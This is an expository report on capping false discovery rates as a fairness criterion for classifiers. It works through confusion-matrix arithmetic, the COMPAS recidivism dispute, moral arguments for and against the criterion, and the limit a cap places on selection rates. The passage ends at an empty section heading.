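# False discovery rate limits as a fairness criterion for binary classifiers, and what they cost in selection rate

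## What a limit on the false discovery rate says

The false discovery rate of a binary classifier is the share of its positive decisions that turn out to be wrong. Capping this rate in every group of people is one of several statistical criteria that researchers have proposed for judging whether automated decisions are fair. A bank that adopts a 10% cap for men and women commits to keeping the default rate among its borrowers of each sex at or below 10%. The cap does not limit how many good applicants the bank refuses, because the rate counts only people who get a loan. A bank that has to lower its default rate to meet the cap will usually have to lend to fewer people.

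A binary classifier uses the information on file about a person to make one of two decisions. The positive decision, Ŷ = 1, selects the person, and the negative decision, Ŷ = 0, does not. Selection may be a benefit, such as a loan, or a burden, such as a fraud inquiry. The classifier predicts an outcome, Y. Y = 1 means that selecting the person is correct (the borrower repays, or the inquiry uncovers a fraud), and Y = 0 means that it is a mistake. The decision-maker learns Y later, if at all. The variable A records the person's group, usually defined by a legally protected characteristic such as sex or race.

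### Counts and rates

The confusion matrix sorts everyone into four cells by decision and outcome. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, fill the cells with invented figures for people on parole. Selection here means predicting that a parolee will fail, for instance by committing a new offence, and Y = 1 means that the parolee does fail.

| Cell | Women | Men |
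|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, and fail | 300 | 600 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, but succeed | 200 | 200 |
| False negatives (FN): not flagged, but fail | 200 | 400 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, and succeed | 300 | 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The only difference between the men's and women's columns is that twice as many men fail. The algorithm identifies the same proportion of failures in both groups. The counts give six rates.

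| Rate | Share | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | of the group with Y = 1: (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 67% |
| Selection rate (s) | of the group selected: (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 53% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | of those with Y = 1 who are selected: TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | of those with Y = 0 who are selected: FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 40% |
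| False discovery rate (FDR) | of the selected with Y = 0: FP / (FP + TP) | 40% | 25% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | of those not selected with Y = 1: FN / (FN + TN) | 40% | 57% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are calculated from the same errors but have different denominators. In each group, the algorithm wrongly flags 200 people. The false positive rate is those 200 divided by everyone who would have succeeded on parole, which is 500 women and 500 men. The false discovery rate is the same 200 divided by everyone flagged, which is 500 women and 800 men. The false positive rate matters to a parolee who will stay out of trouble, because it is the chance of being flagged anyway. A parole officer doesn't yet know which flagged people will stay out of trouble, and so needs the false discovery rate, the chance that a flag is wrong. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment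 & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes error rates calculated over the true labels from those calculated over the predicted labels.

A little bookkeeping connects the two. The number of false positives equals the false positive rate times the number of people with Y = 0, and it also equals the false discovery rate times the number selected. Setting these equal and dividing by the size of the group gives

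FDR = FPR × (1 − π) / s.

The false discovery rate is 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.50, or 40%, for the women and 0.40 × 0.33 / 0.53, or 25%, for the men. Groups with the same false positive rate can therefore have quite different false discovery rates, and vice versa.

In real data, the group with the higher false positive rate can have the lower false discovery rate. COMPAS is a commercial score from Northpointe that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over two years, and treated a medium or high score as a positive prediction. It counted 805 false positives and 1,369 true positives among Black defendants, and 349 false positives and 505 true positives among white defendants. The false positive rate was 44.9% for Black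 defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, the disparity that made the investigation famous. But the same counts give a false discovery rate of 37.0% for Black defendants and 40.9% for white defendants.

### The cap

With α as the limit, the constraint reads

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) ≤ α for every group a.

The upright bar means "given that". Among the people in group a whom the classifier selects, the probability that a selection was a mistake may not exceed α. In counts, at most a share α of the group's selections may be false positives, so a 20% cap allows one false positive for every four correct selections. The invented parole algorithm would meet a 40% cap for both sexes but a 30% cap only for men.

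Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, state the constraint in a slightly more general form, P(Y ≠ Ŷ | Ŷ = c, A = a) ≤ α, where c may be any class the classifier assigns. Setting c = 1 gives the cap above. They present it as a modification of an older requirement that these error shares be the same in all groups. Error shares of 3% in one group and 10% in another satisfy a 10% cap but not the older requirement, while shares of 12% in both groups satisfy only the older requirement.

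When the classifier selects nobody from a group, the group's false discovery rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so a convention must assign it a value. Rava and colleagues count the denominator as at least one, which makes the rate zero. A bank that refuses every applicant then satisfies every cap. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, rule this out with a selection floor, a minimum share λ of people whom the classifier must select.

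### A cap on the whole population

Keswani and colleagues limit the false discovery rate among everyone selected, rather than within each group. Their constraint, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1) ≤ α, does not condition on A, so it restricts each group's rate much less than a separate limit for each group would.

Suppose a classifier selects 900 people from group A, 10% of them wrongly, and 100 people from group B, 55% of them wrongly. It makes 90 mistakes in A and 55 in B, so its overall false discovery rate is 14.5%. It meets a population cap of 15% even though more than half of its selections in group B are wrong.

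This is because the overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the selected. A group that makes up few of the selected therefore has little effect on it. In the example, if the rate in group A fell to 5.5%, every selection in group B could be a mistake and the overall rate would still be just under 15%. Capping every group's rate at α does cap the overall rate at α, because an average of rates that are each at most α is also at most α.

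The overall false discovery rate and the rates for each group also differ in real data. In ProPublica's counts, the rate across all defendants was 38.6%, so COMPAS would have met a population cap of 40% while exceeding it for white defendants. Rava and colleagues trained a classifier on Broward County data with a target of 25%. The overall rate was close to the target, but the rates for individual racial groups were far from it, even though the same model and cut-off applied to everyone.

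Keswani and colleagues tested their method on Californian income data in which 93% of the people were white and 7% Black, with α at 15%. If a classifier selected people in those proportions and had a false discovery rate of 8.6% among white people, every selected Black person could be a false positive and the overall rate would still be within the 15% cap. They report no such result, and they address group disparities by other means, including a constraint on the difference in selection rates.

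Each group's false discovery rate is also an average over its subgroups, so a cap that holds for women and for Black applicants may fail for Black women if they make up a small share of those selected in both groups. Anyone who sets a cap "for every group" must therefore specify the groups. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a system for training classifiers under fairness constraints, lets users define the groups, including by combinations of characteristics.

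### Bounds on the ratio and on the difference

Much of the literature on fair classification compares the groups' rates without setting a maximum for any of them. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, describe two ways to limit the disparity. The τ-rule requires the lowest group rate divided by the highest to be at least τ, a number between 0 and 1. The other limits the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Zhang and colleagues require the difference between any two groups' rates to be at most a tolerance ε, and their system does not support ratios. Setting τ = 1 or ε = 0 requires equal rates.

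Three imaginary classifiers, each selecting 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, show how far the four constraints can disagree.

| False discovery rates | Every group at most 15% | Population at most 15% | Ratio at least 0.8 | Difference at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 55% | fails | passes (14.5%) | fails (0.18) | fails (45) |
| A 60%, B 62% | fails | fails (60.2%) | passes (0.97) | passes (2) |
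| A 2%, B 6% | passes | passes (2.4%) | fails (0.33) | passes (4) |

A classifier that is wrong about most of the people it selects can pass both comparative tests if its false discovery rate is about the same in each group. A very accurate classifier can fail the ratio test over a gap of a few percentage points, because a small difference between two low rates can be a large relative difference. The ratio also depends on whether one compares the shares of incorrect or correct selections. False discovery rates of 2% and 6% have a ratio of 0.33, while the corresponding shares of correct selections, 98% and 94%, also differ by four points but have a ratio of 0.96.

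A cap of α on every group's false discovery rate loosely limits the difference between any two groups' rates, which can be at most α. It does not limit their ratio. Celis and colleagues use a general constraint that gives each group's rate its own lower and upper bound. These bounds guarantee that the ratio is at least the smallest lower bound divided by the largest upper bound. A pure cap has a lower bound of zero, so the guaranteed minimum ratio is zero.

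### The names

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995 for researchers who test many hypotheses at once. They defined it as the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that were rejected by mistake. Classification researchers borrowed the term by treating each selected person as a discovery. Berk and colleagues object that a prediction about a parolee involves no null hypothesis, and use "conditional use error" instead. Rava and colleagues prefer "false selection rate". Many other papers report the complement, one minus the false discovery rate, as positive predictive value or precision. In predictive policing, the complement is called the "hit rate".

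Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, say that a classifier "has false discovery rate τ" when τ is the ratio of the two groups' false discovery rates. This usage can mislead readers, because a value of 0.8 then means that the groups' rates are fairly close, whereas in the ordinary sense it means that four selections in five are wrong.

"Predictive parity" has two established meanings. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a score satisfies predictive parity at a given cut-off if the people above the cut-off are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. This condition applies only to the people selected, and it amounts to equal false discovery rates. Zhang and colleagues also require equal false omission rates, so that negative decisions are equally reliable across groups too. The definition in *Algorithmic Fairness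 with Feedback* (2023) likewise covers both negative and positive decisions. Celis and colleagues call parity of false discovery rates and parity of false omission rates two types of predictive parity.

The confusion persists in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), whose formula for predictive parity compares the groups among *negative* predictions only, although the paper describes its test as one for disparities in positive predictive value. The parole example shows that the choice of formula can change whether an algorithm satisfies parity. Berk and colleagues retune the algorithm for men so that it flags 800 of the 1,000 who fail instead of 600, while false positives stay at 200. The men's false omission rate drops to 40%, the same as the women's, so parity would hold under the 2025 formula. But the men's false discovery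 rate is now 20% and the women's is 40%, so parity fails under the definitions used by Chouldechova and by Zhang and colleagues.

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) uses "predictive parity" only for equal positive predictive values, and "sufficiency" for equal positive predictive values together with equal false omission rates. This report uses both terms in the same way. Predictive parity therefore requires false discovery rates to be equal across groups, whatever their level, and places no condition on the people the classifier does not select.

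## The case for treating false discoveries as a question of fairness, and the case against

A high false discovery rate is a defect in any classifier, but a bank that makes many bad loans may be incompetent without being unfair to anyone. People who treat the rate as a matter of fairness make three arguments. The first is that a positive decision should mean the same thing for every group. The second is that mistaken selections should not burden the selected members of one group more than those of another. The third is that an auditor can check this rate in settings where they can't measure the true and false positive rates. The strength of each argument depends on whether selection is a burden, such as a police stop, or a benefit, such as a loan.

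### Equal meaning

Officials usually act on a positive prediction in the same way, whoever it concerns. Those who treat false discoveries as a question of fairness argue that this is justified only if the prediction is equally good evidence about each person, so positive predictions should come true equally often in every group.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, apply this reasoning to COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. Among those who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, so a judge can interpret a seven the same way for both groups. They would call it a violation of equal treatment if the score rated white defendants higher than equally risky Black defendants to even out its errors.

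COMPAS does much worse on this test when the groups are men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who gives the label equal weight for both sexes overestimates the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The argument does not lead directly to a cap on the false discovery rate, partly because it concerns individual scores, while a cap applies to everyone above a cut-off. Baumann and colleagues stress that each score can mean the same thing in every group while the groups' false discovery rates differ. About 40% of the defendants who scored seven did not reoffend, compared with 19% of those who scored ten. If one group's flagged members had mostly scored seven and another's had mostly scored ten, the first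 group's false discovery rate would be much higher.

The argument also supports requiring equal false discovery rates across groups, but a cap allows them to differ. Under a 10% cap, an official knows only that at least 90% of the selections in each group are correct. That is enough for an official who needs the evidence to meet a minimum standard, but not for one who has to compare people from different groups.

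The argument for equal meaning applies clearly to policing. If searches of white drivers turn up contraband 30% of the time and searches of Black drivers 15% of the time, the police are on average acting on weaker evidence against Black drivers. Similarly, a benefits agency is on average acting on weaker evidence against immigrants if its fraud inquiries clear 85% of the immigrants it investigates and 70% of everyone else. A high false discovery rate for a group is a sign that the authorities may be too quick to suspect its members.

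With loans, the warning sign is a low false discovery rate rather than a high one. If 3% of female borrowers default and 10% of male borrowers do, the bank may have demanded more of women, although average default rates are an imperfect guide to the standard a bank applies. The women it refused would then have a grievance, but a 10% cap would not help them, because it sets no lower limit and the women's rate is already well below it. So a cap can detect one kind of discrimination when a classifier assigns burdens but miss the corresponding kind when it assigns benefits.

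### The burden of mistakes

An inquiry into an honest person's benefit claim takes up their time, worries them and may cost them income. An agency that accepts more such mistakes per selection in one group than in another subjects that group's selected members to more undeserved harm. Unless it has a good reason for the difference, it treats them unfairly.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, set out the moral choices in an argument of this kind. Someone has to decide how much good or harm each decision does to the person concerned, which groups to compare, which people within those groups have equal moral claims, and what pattern of outcomes counts as just. If the people with equal claims are those selected, the average value of selection to members of group a is

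w₁₁ × (1 − FDRₐ) + w₁₀ × FDRₐ,

where w₁₁ is the value to a person of a correct selection and w₁₀ the value of a mistaken one. For a fraud inquiry, one might count the harm to a fraudster as zero, because it is deserved, and the harm to an honest claimant as −1. The average is then simply −FDRₐ.

Different theories of justice give different constraints. Egalitarianism requires the same average for every group, which is predictive parity. The maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, calls for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, which here means minimising the highest group false discovery rate. Sufficientarianism holds that everyone should reach some minimum and that inequalities above it are acceptable. If the minimum is −α, no group's false discovery rate may exceed α, so a cap on the rate is a sufficientarian criterion.

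On this reading, the cap avoids the levelling-down objection, a standard complaint that egalitarian rules can be satisfied by making the better-off group worse off, which helps nobody. An agency could equalise its false discovery rates by investigating more honest people in the group with the lower rate, but a cap gives it no reason to do so. However, a cap no longer addresses the original complaint that one group bears *more* than another. Anyone defending it has to argue that no group should have to endure mistaken selection above a certain level, and then say what that level is.

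The argument is especially strong for pretrial detention, because a mistake can mean weeks or months in jail for someone who would have committed no crime. For loans, the argument depends on how default affects borrowers. If a defaulter loses a home or a good credit record, w₁₀ may be negative, and a cap on the false discovery rate protects borrowers from loans that will hurt them. If a defaulter ends up no worse off than a borrower who repays, only the lender loses from the default. In that case w₁₁ and w₁₀ are equal, and the false discovery rate drops out of the formula.

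*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives lending as an example of a setting where false positives do more harm than false negatives. The classifier minimises an objective that represents this harm as a single cost, without distinguishing the bank's losses from the borrower's. A bank has its own reasons to avoid bad loans, but avoiding them is a matter of fairness to borrowers only if the loans are bad for borrowers too.

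### What an auditor can check

Zeng and colleagues also argue that a fairness measure is easier to check if it depends only on the people selected. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The true and false positive rates require that information, so an auditor cannot readily verify them. The false discovery rate can be calculated from borrowers' repayment records alone.

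Suppose a bank lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them default. Its false discovery rate is 10%. If all 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, the false positive rate is 80 out of 280, or 29%. If all 200 would have repaid, it is 80 out of 80, or 100%. The true positive rate could be anything from 78% to 100%. A regulator who demanded equal true positive rates for men and women would be relying on guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

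Being easy to check is a reason to choose a criterion only if the criterion already has some moral justification. The share of applicants whose surnames begin with B is also easy to check, but it has no bearing on fairness.

Police stops and fraud inquiries resemble loans in that the authorities learn the truth mainly about the people they investigate. But a rough estimate of the offending rate can sometimes determine the false positive rate almost exactly. Suppose police search 100 of 10,000 drivers and find contraband on 20, so the false discovery rate is 80%. If no more than 5% of the other 9,900 drivers carry contraband, the false positive rate must be between 0.80% and 0.84%, because nearly all the drivers are innocent. The true positive rate could still be anywhere from 4% to 100%. For rare offences, the checking argument is therefore a weaker reason to ignore the false positive rate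 than it is for loans.

A limit on the false discovery rate of detention can't be checked, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to commit the crime that the judge feared, so nobody can tell which detentions were mistakes. Officials can measure only the share of released defendants who reoffend. This is the false omission rate when detention is treated as the positive decision, but it becomes the false discovery rate if release is treated as the positive decision instead. A cap on this rate would be easy to check, but it would protect the public from dangerous releases and do nothing for people wrongly held in jail.

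Researchers could calculate a false discovery rate for COMPAS only because flagged defendants were not always detained. Defendants with medium or high scores were more likely to stay in jail before trial, but many were free long enough to be arrested again. The defendants in ProPublica's data were out of jail for an average of 623 days. The resulting figures measure how often the score was wrong, but do not measure how often judges were wrong to detain.

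### The COMPAS dispute

The disagreement about which errors matter became a public controversy in May 2016, when ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS. Broward County used the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people, kept only those scored before trial, and searched court records for new arrests. It counted medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in people with those scores.

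ProPublica based its complaint on a comparison of Black and white defendants who later behaved the same way. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 48% of white defendants low risk but only 28% of Black defendants. On these figures, the score was too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones.

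Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique. According to ProPublica's reply, the company argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. It said the error rates differed because the groups "happen to have different distributions of scores", and that those errors were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

ProPublica's own tables largely support Northpointe's factual claim about flags, since 37% of the flags for Black defendants and 41% of those for white defendants were wrong. The error rates for low scores differed more, with 35% of Black defendants rated low risk having a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants.

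ProPublica's reply did not deny that flags were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. It argued that the results look different "from the perspective of the defendants", and compared the share of each group that was flagged with the share that reoffended. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, while 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, while 39% reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

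The same reply confused the two disputed error rates. It stated that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of white ones, but those figures are the shares of *non-reoffenders* who were flagged as higher risk. Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Taken literally, the sentence would mean that COMPAS failed Northpointe's test as well as ProPublica's.

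ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a second mistake when it infers from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Northpointe had accused the journalists of ignoring base rates, and they answered partly with these ratios, which measure how much a flag multiplies the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But the odds after a flag also depend on the odds before it, which were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants and 966 to 1,488 for white defendants. Multiplying these odds by the ratios gives about 1.70 and 1.45, or probabilities of 63% and 59%, so flagged Black defendants were more likely to reoffend.

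ProPublica also made an argument that depends on neither rate. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. If that gap reflected race alone, it would be troubling whatever the error rates. But COMPAS uses more than 100 factors and the regression controlled for only a few of them, so the gap could come from other differences between the defendants.

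Academics soon showed that no cut-off would have satisfied everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered a score where Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffend at the same rate. If Black defendants reoffend more overall, such a score must flag a larger share of them, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of scholars independently reached the same conclusion. One of them, Alexandra Chouldechova, reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Predictions about white defendants remained 59% correct, while those about Black defendants rose from 63% to 69% correct.

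Chouldechova's exercise made predictive parity worse without raising either group's false discovery rate. It widened the gap between the two rates from 4 percentage points to 10 by lowering the rate for Black defendants from 37% to 31%, while the rate for white defendants stayed at 41%. Both versions of the score would have met a cap of 42%. The well-known conflict arises when two kinds of rate must each be equal across groups, so a decision-maker who only has to keep false discovery rates below a ceiling may have room to even out the false positive rates as well.

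Both sides also used faulty data. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow people scored after 1 April 2014 for the full two years. It rightly dropped those who had not reoffended, but Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that it had kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| Rate | Black, as published | White, as published | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
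|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% | 45% | 51% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the false positive rate involves only people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect their data. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more. Flags were still about equally reliable for both races, but about half were wrong for each, and slightly more than half for white defendants. Under a 40% cap on the false discovery rate, COMPAS would have passed for Black defendants on the published data but failed for both races on the corrected data. The false discovery rate may be easier to observe than the false positive rate, but it is also more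 easily distorted by a sample that contains too many or too few people with Y = 1.

A deeper problem is that Y stands for a new arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, because of heavier policing in Black neighbourhoods or bias in the decision to arrest. Some flags of Black defendants would then count as correct when flags of white defendants who behaved the same way would count as false. The measured false discovery rate for Black defendants would be too low relative to the rate for white defendants, and a cap could appear to protect Black defendants when it did not. Fraud inquiries carry a similar risk if investigators search some people's files more thoroughly than others'.

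### The innocent person's objection

A law-abiding person cares most about how likely the classifier is to flag her, which is the false positive rate for her group. She cares much less about the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who are law-abiding.

An agency can lower its false discovery rate without reducing the number of people it wrongly flags. When Berk and colleagues retuned their hypothetical parole algorithm, the false discovery rate for men fell from 25% to 20%, but the algorithm still flagged 200 men who would have succeeded on parole.

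Equal false discovery rates can also hide very unequal treatment. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 people, with 1,000 offenders in the first and 100 in the second. Police search 1,000 people in the first and 100 in the second, and half the people they search in each are innocent. They have then searched 500 of the 9,000 innocent residents of the first neighbourhood, or 5.6%, and 50 of the 9,900 in the second, or 0.5%. An innocent person is about eleven times as likely to be searched in the first neighbourhood, but the false discovery rate is 50% in both, so any cap of 50% or more allows this disparity.

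Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped devise a rival criterion based on equal error rates, told ProPublica that predictive parity "corresponds to 'optimal discrimination'". He worries that one group will bear the consequences of the classifier's uncertainty. On this view, the burden argument is wrong to compare everyone police have searched, because the guilty and innocent people among them do not have the same claim to be left alone. It should compare innocent people, who have the same claim whether or not police have searched them.

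One reply is that a judge or parole officer cannot yet tell who is innocent and needs to know how far to trust a flag. This explains why the false discovery rate is useful in the courtroom, but not why a legislature or an auditor reviewing thousands of cases with known outcomes should disregard the false positive rate.

A better reply is that when base rates differ, an agency will often have to apply different cut-offs to different groups to equalize false positive rates, so two people with the same estimated risk will be treated differently. Chouldechova accepts this, telling ProPublica that to create equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently." Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is unfair, but they also think the unequal errors create an obligation to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. Their suggestion is valuable because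 it reduces the harm of each mistake, whichever error rate one uses.

The false positive rate is also an incomplete measure, because it can be low even when most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claimants are committing fraud, and an algorithm flags all of them along with 5% of the honest claimants. Its false positive rate is only 5%, but it has flagged 495 honest people, and 83% of its flags are wrong. If the agency suspended payments to everyone flagged, about five of every six suspensions would affect an honest person. A cap on the false discovery rate would forbid this outcome, which a requirement of equal false positive rates would allow.

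For burdens, then, the objection shows that a false discovery cap is not sufficient for fairness, but not that it is unnecessary. The cap prevents an authority from acting against any group on evidence that is poor overall, while a limit on the false positive rate restricts how many innocent people the authority disturbs.

A similar objection applies to loans. A creditworthy applicant cares about the chance of being approved, which is the true positive rate. A cap on the false discovery rate does not protect that chance, and may reduce it if the bank meets the cap by lending less.

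### Choosing by whether the decision punishes or helps

Much of this disagreement depends on how selection affects people, and one widely used guide starts from that question. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free toolkit for auditing classifiers. Early users, both data scientists and policymakers, complained that it offered many measures and no help in choosing among them. The team therefore worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a diagram that leads from questions about a policy to suitable measures. One question is whether the resulting interventions will help or hurt people.

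Saleiro and colleagues recommend looking at false positives when an intervention is punitive or very expensive, using the false discovery rate, the false positive rate or both. A housing inspection that may end in a fine is punitive. When the intervention is mainly assistive, such as housing help for people at risk of homelessness, they recommend looking at the people the classifier misses, using the false omission rate or the false negative rate (the share of those with Y = 1 whom it does not select).

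This advice is consistent with the burden argument on fraud inquiries, searches and detention. It also counts against treating a false discovery cap on loans as a protection for applicants, since a loan normally helps the borrower. But the distinction between punishing and helping does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because a flag that may lead to jail is punitive, and the advice for punitive decisions covers both ProPublica's preferred rate and Northpointe's.

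Saleiro and colleagues applied the advice to a project in a large American city, which planned to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system. About 73% of the model's top 150 did return. The team set aside the other 27%, reasoning that unneeded help would do them no harm, and examined the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. But a 27% false discovery rate means that about 40 of the 150 places go to people who would not have returned anyway. Other people miss out on those places, so when a benefit is scarce, the false discovery rate can matter to people who were never selected.

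The team's audit of a police department's early-warning system examined wrong flags by group. The system predicted which officers would have an adverse incident with the public in the following year, so that the department could offer them training, counselling or other support. It used more than 20 million records covering 15 years. The researchers tested candidate models on later periods than those used for training, ran a pilot in 2016 and deployed the system in November 2017. It identified 10–15% more of the high-risk officers than the department's previous system and had a 40% lower false positive rate.

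An officer might welcome counselling or resent the suspicion that came with it. The team examined both false discovery and false omission rates. Flags were more often wrong for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for African American officers. Among officers it did not flag, the model was also somewhat more likely to overlook risk in those who were female, divorced or African American.

The audit compared each group's false discovery rate with that of a reference group but set no maximum. Among the 100 officers the model ranked highest, its precision was 28%, so 72% of those flags were wrong. The toolkit's example tolerance, based on the "80% rule", accepts any rate between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. If the reference group's rate were 72%, another group's could reach 90% and still pass. A department that regarded a flag as a mark against an officer would have good reason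 to want a maximum as well.

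## How a cap limits the share of people selected

A maximum false discovery rate also limits how many people a bank or a police department can select. That limit depends on the cap, the group's base rate and how much the available information reveals about each person. The arithmetic is the same for every group, so it is easiest to follow for one.

### The ceiling

There are two ways to count a group's correct selections. As a share of the group, they equal the selection rate times the share of selections that are correct, s(1 − FDR). They also equal the base rate times the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier selects, π × TPR. Therefore

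s(1 − FDR) = π × TPR.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, express the same relation as a fraction. They write the selection rate as π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and precision, which is 1 − FDR, as π × TPR divided by the selection rate. In the invented parole example, the algorithm flags 53% of the men, and 75% of those flags are correct. It flags 60% of the 67% who fail. Multiplying either pair of percentages shows that about 40% of all the men are correctly flagged.

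The true positive rate cannot exceed 1, so s(1 − FDR) cannot exceed π. Under a cap of α, at least a share 1 − α of the selections must be correct. Together these give a ceiling on the selection rate:

s ≤ π / (1 − α).

The ceiling applies even to a decision-maker with perfect foresight, who could select everyone with Y = 1 and no one else. Selecting more people would mean knowingly adding people with Y = 0, who can make up at most a share α of those selected. If the base rate is 20% and the cap is 10%, the decision-maker can select the 20 people in every 100 with Y = 1 and about two with Y = 0, so the ceiling is 22.2%.

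The same formula gives the lowest false discovery rate any classifier can have at a given selection rate, which is 1 − π/s when s is larger than π. If a city has to enrol 40% of its households in a programme for which only 20% qualify, at least half of the households it enrols will not qualify. Better data could not lower that minimum, so the city would have to shrink the programme or widen the definition of who qualifies.

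When the base rate is at least 1 − α, the ceiling is 100% or more and has no effect. If 95% of applicants would repay, a bank with a 10% cap can lend to all of them. The ceiling matters most when Y = 1 is rare, as with fraud. If 1% of benefit claimants are committing fraud, an agency with a 50% cap can investigate at most 2% of claimants.

COMPAS flagged more than 55% of Black defendants, which is too many to meet a 20% cap. In Barenstein's corrected data, 43% of Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, so any score that met the cap could have flagged at most 54% of them.

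### The FDR frontier

Real classifiers usually fall short of the ceiling because nobody knows the outcomes in advance. Lenders typically work from a score that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. *Comment*, a 2006 note on credit scoring, explains that lenders use scores because they need to control the share of applications they decline. They can change that share by moving the cut-off on a score, but a model that outputs only "default" or "repay" fixes it.

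Suppose the score is calibrated, so that among people with a score of η, a share η have Y = 1. Selecting one of these people is a mistake with probability 1 − η. The false discovery rate of any set of selected people is therefore the average of 1 − η among them. The way to keep this average as low as possible at a given selection rate is to take the highest scores first, because replacing a selected person with someone who has a higher score always lowers it. If η(u) is the score of the person who ranks a share u of the way down from the top, the lowest attainable rate is

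FDR*(s) = (1/s) ∫₀ˢ (1 − η(u)) du.

This curve is the FDR frontier. It starts at the risk of the highest-scoring people, where risk means the chance that selecting a person is a mistake. It never falls as s increases, because each additional person is at least as risky as those already selected. When the classifier selects everyone, the FDR is 1 − π. Under a cap of α, the classifier can select people up to the point where the frontier rises above α.

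The frontier depends on both the base rate and how informative the score is. A useless score gives everyone the same value, π, so its frontier is flat at 1 − π, and a cap below that level rules out selecting anyone. A score that predicts every outcome perfectly has a frontier of zero until s reaches π, after which the frontier follows 1 − π/s. Every other calibrated score has a frontier between these two.

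Even when a score is informative, a cap can rule out selecting anyone. If the highest score in a group is 0.7, every selection has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, so no selection meets a 20% cap. The ceiling does not reflect this limit because it is calculated assuming perfect foresight.

In a simple case, a group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its base rate is 50%. If the classifier selects the top share s, their scores range from 1 − s to 1 and average 1 − s/2, so the false discovery rate is s/2. A 20% cap therefore lets the classifier select at most 40% of the group, compared with 62.5% under perfect foresight. If the classifier must select at least 60% of the group, the false discovery rate is at least 30%.

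| Share selected | FDR with evenly spread scores | Chance that the last person selected is a mistake | FDR with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

### The average and the last person selected

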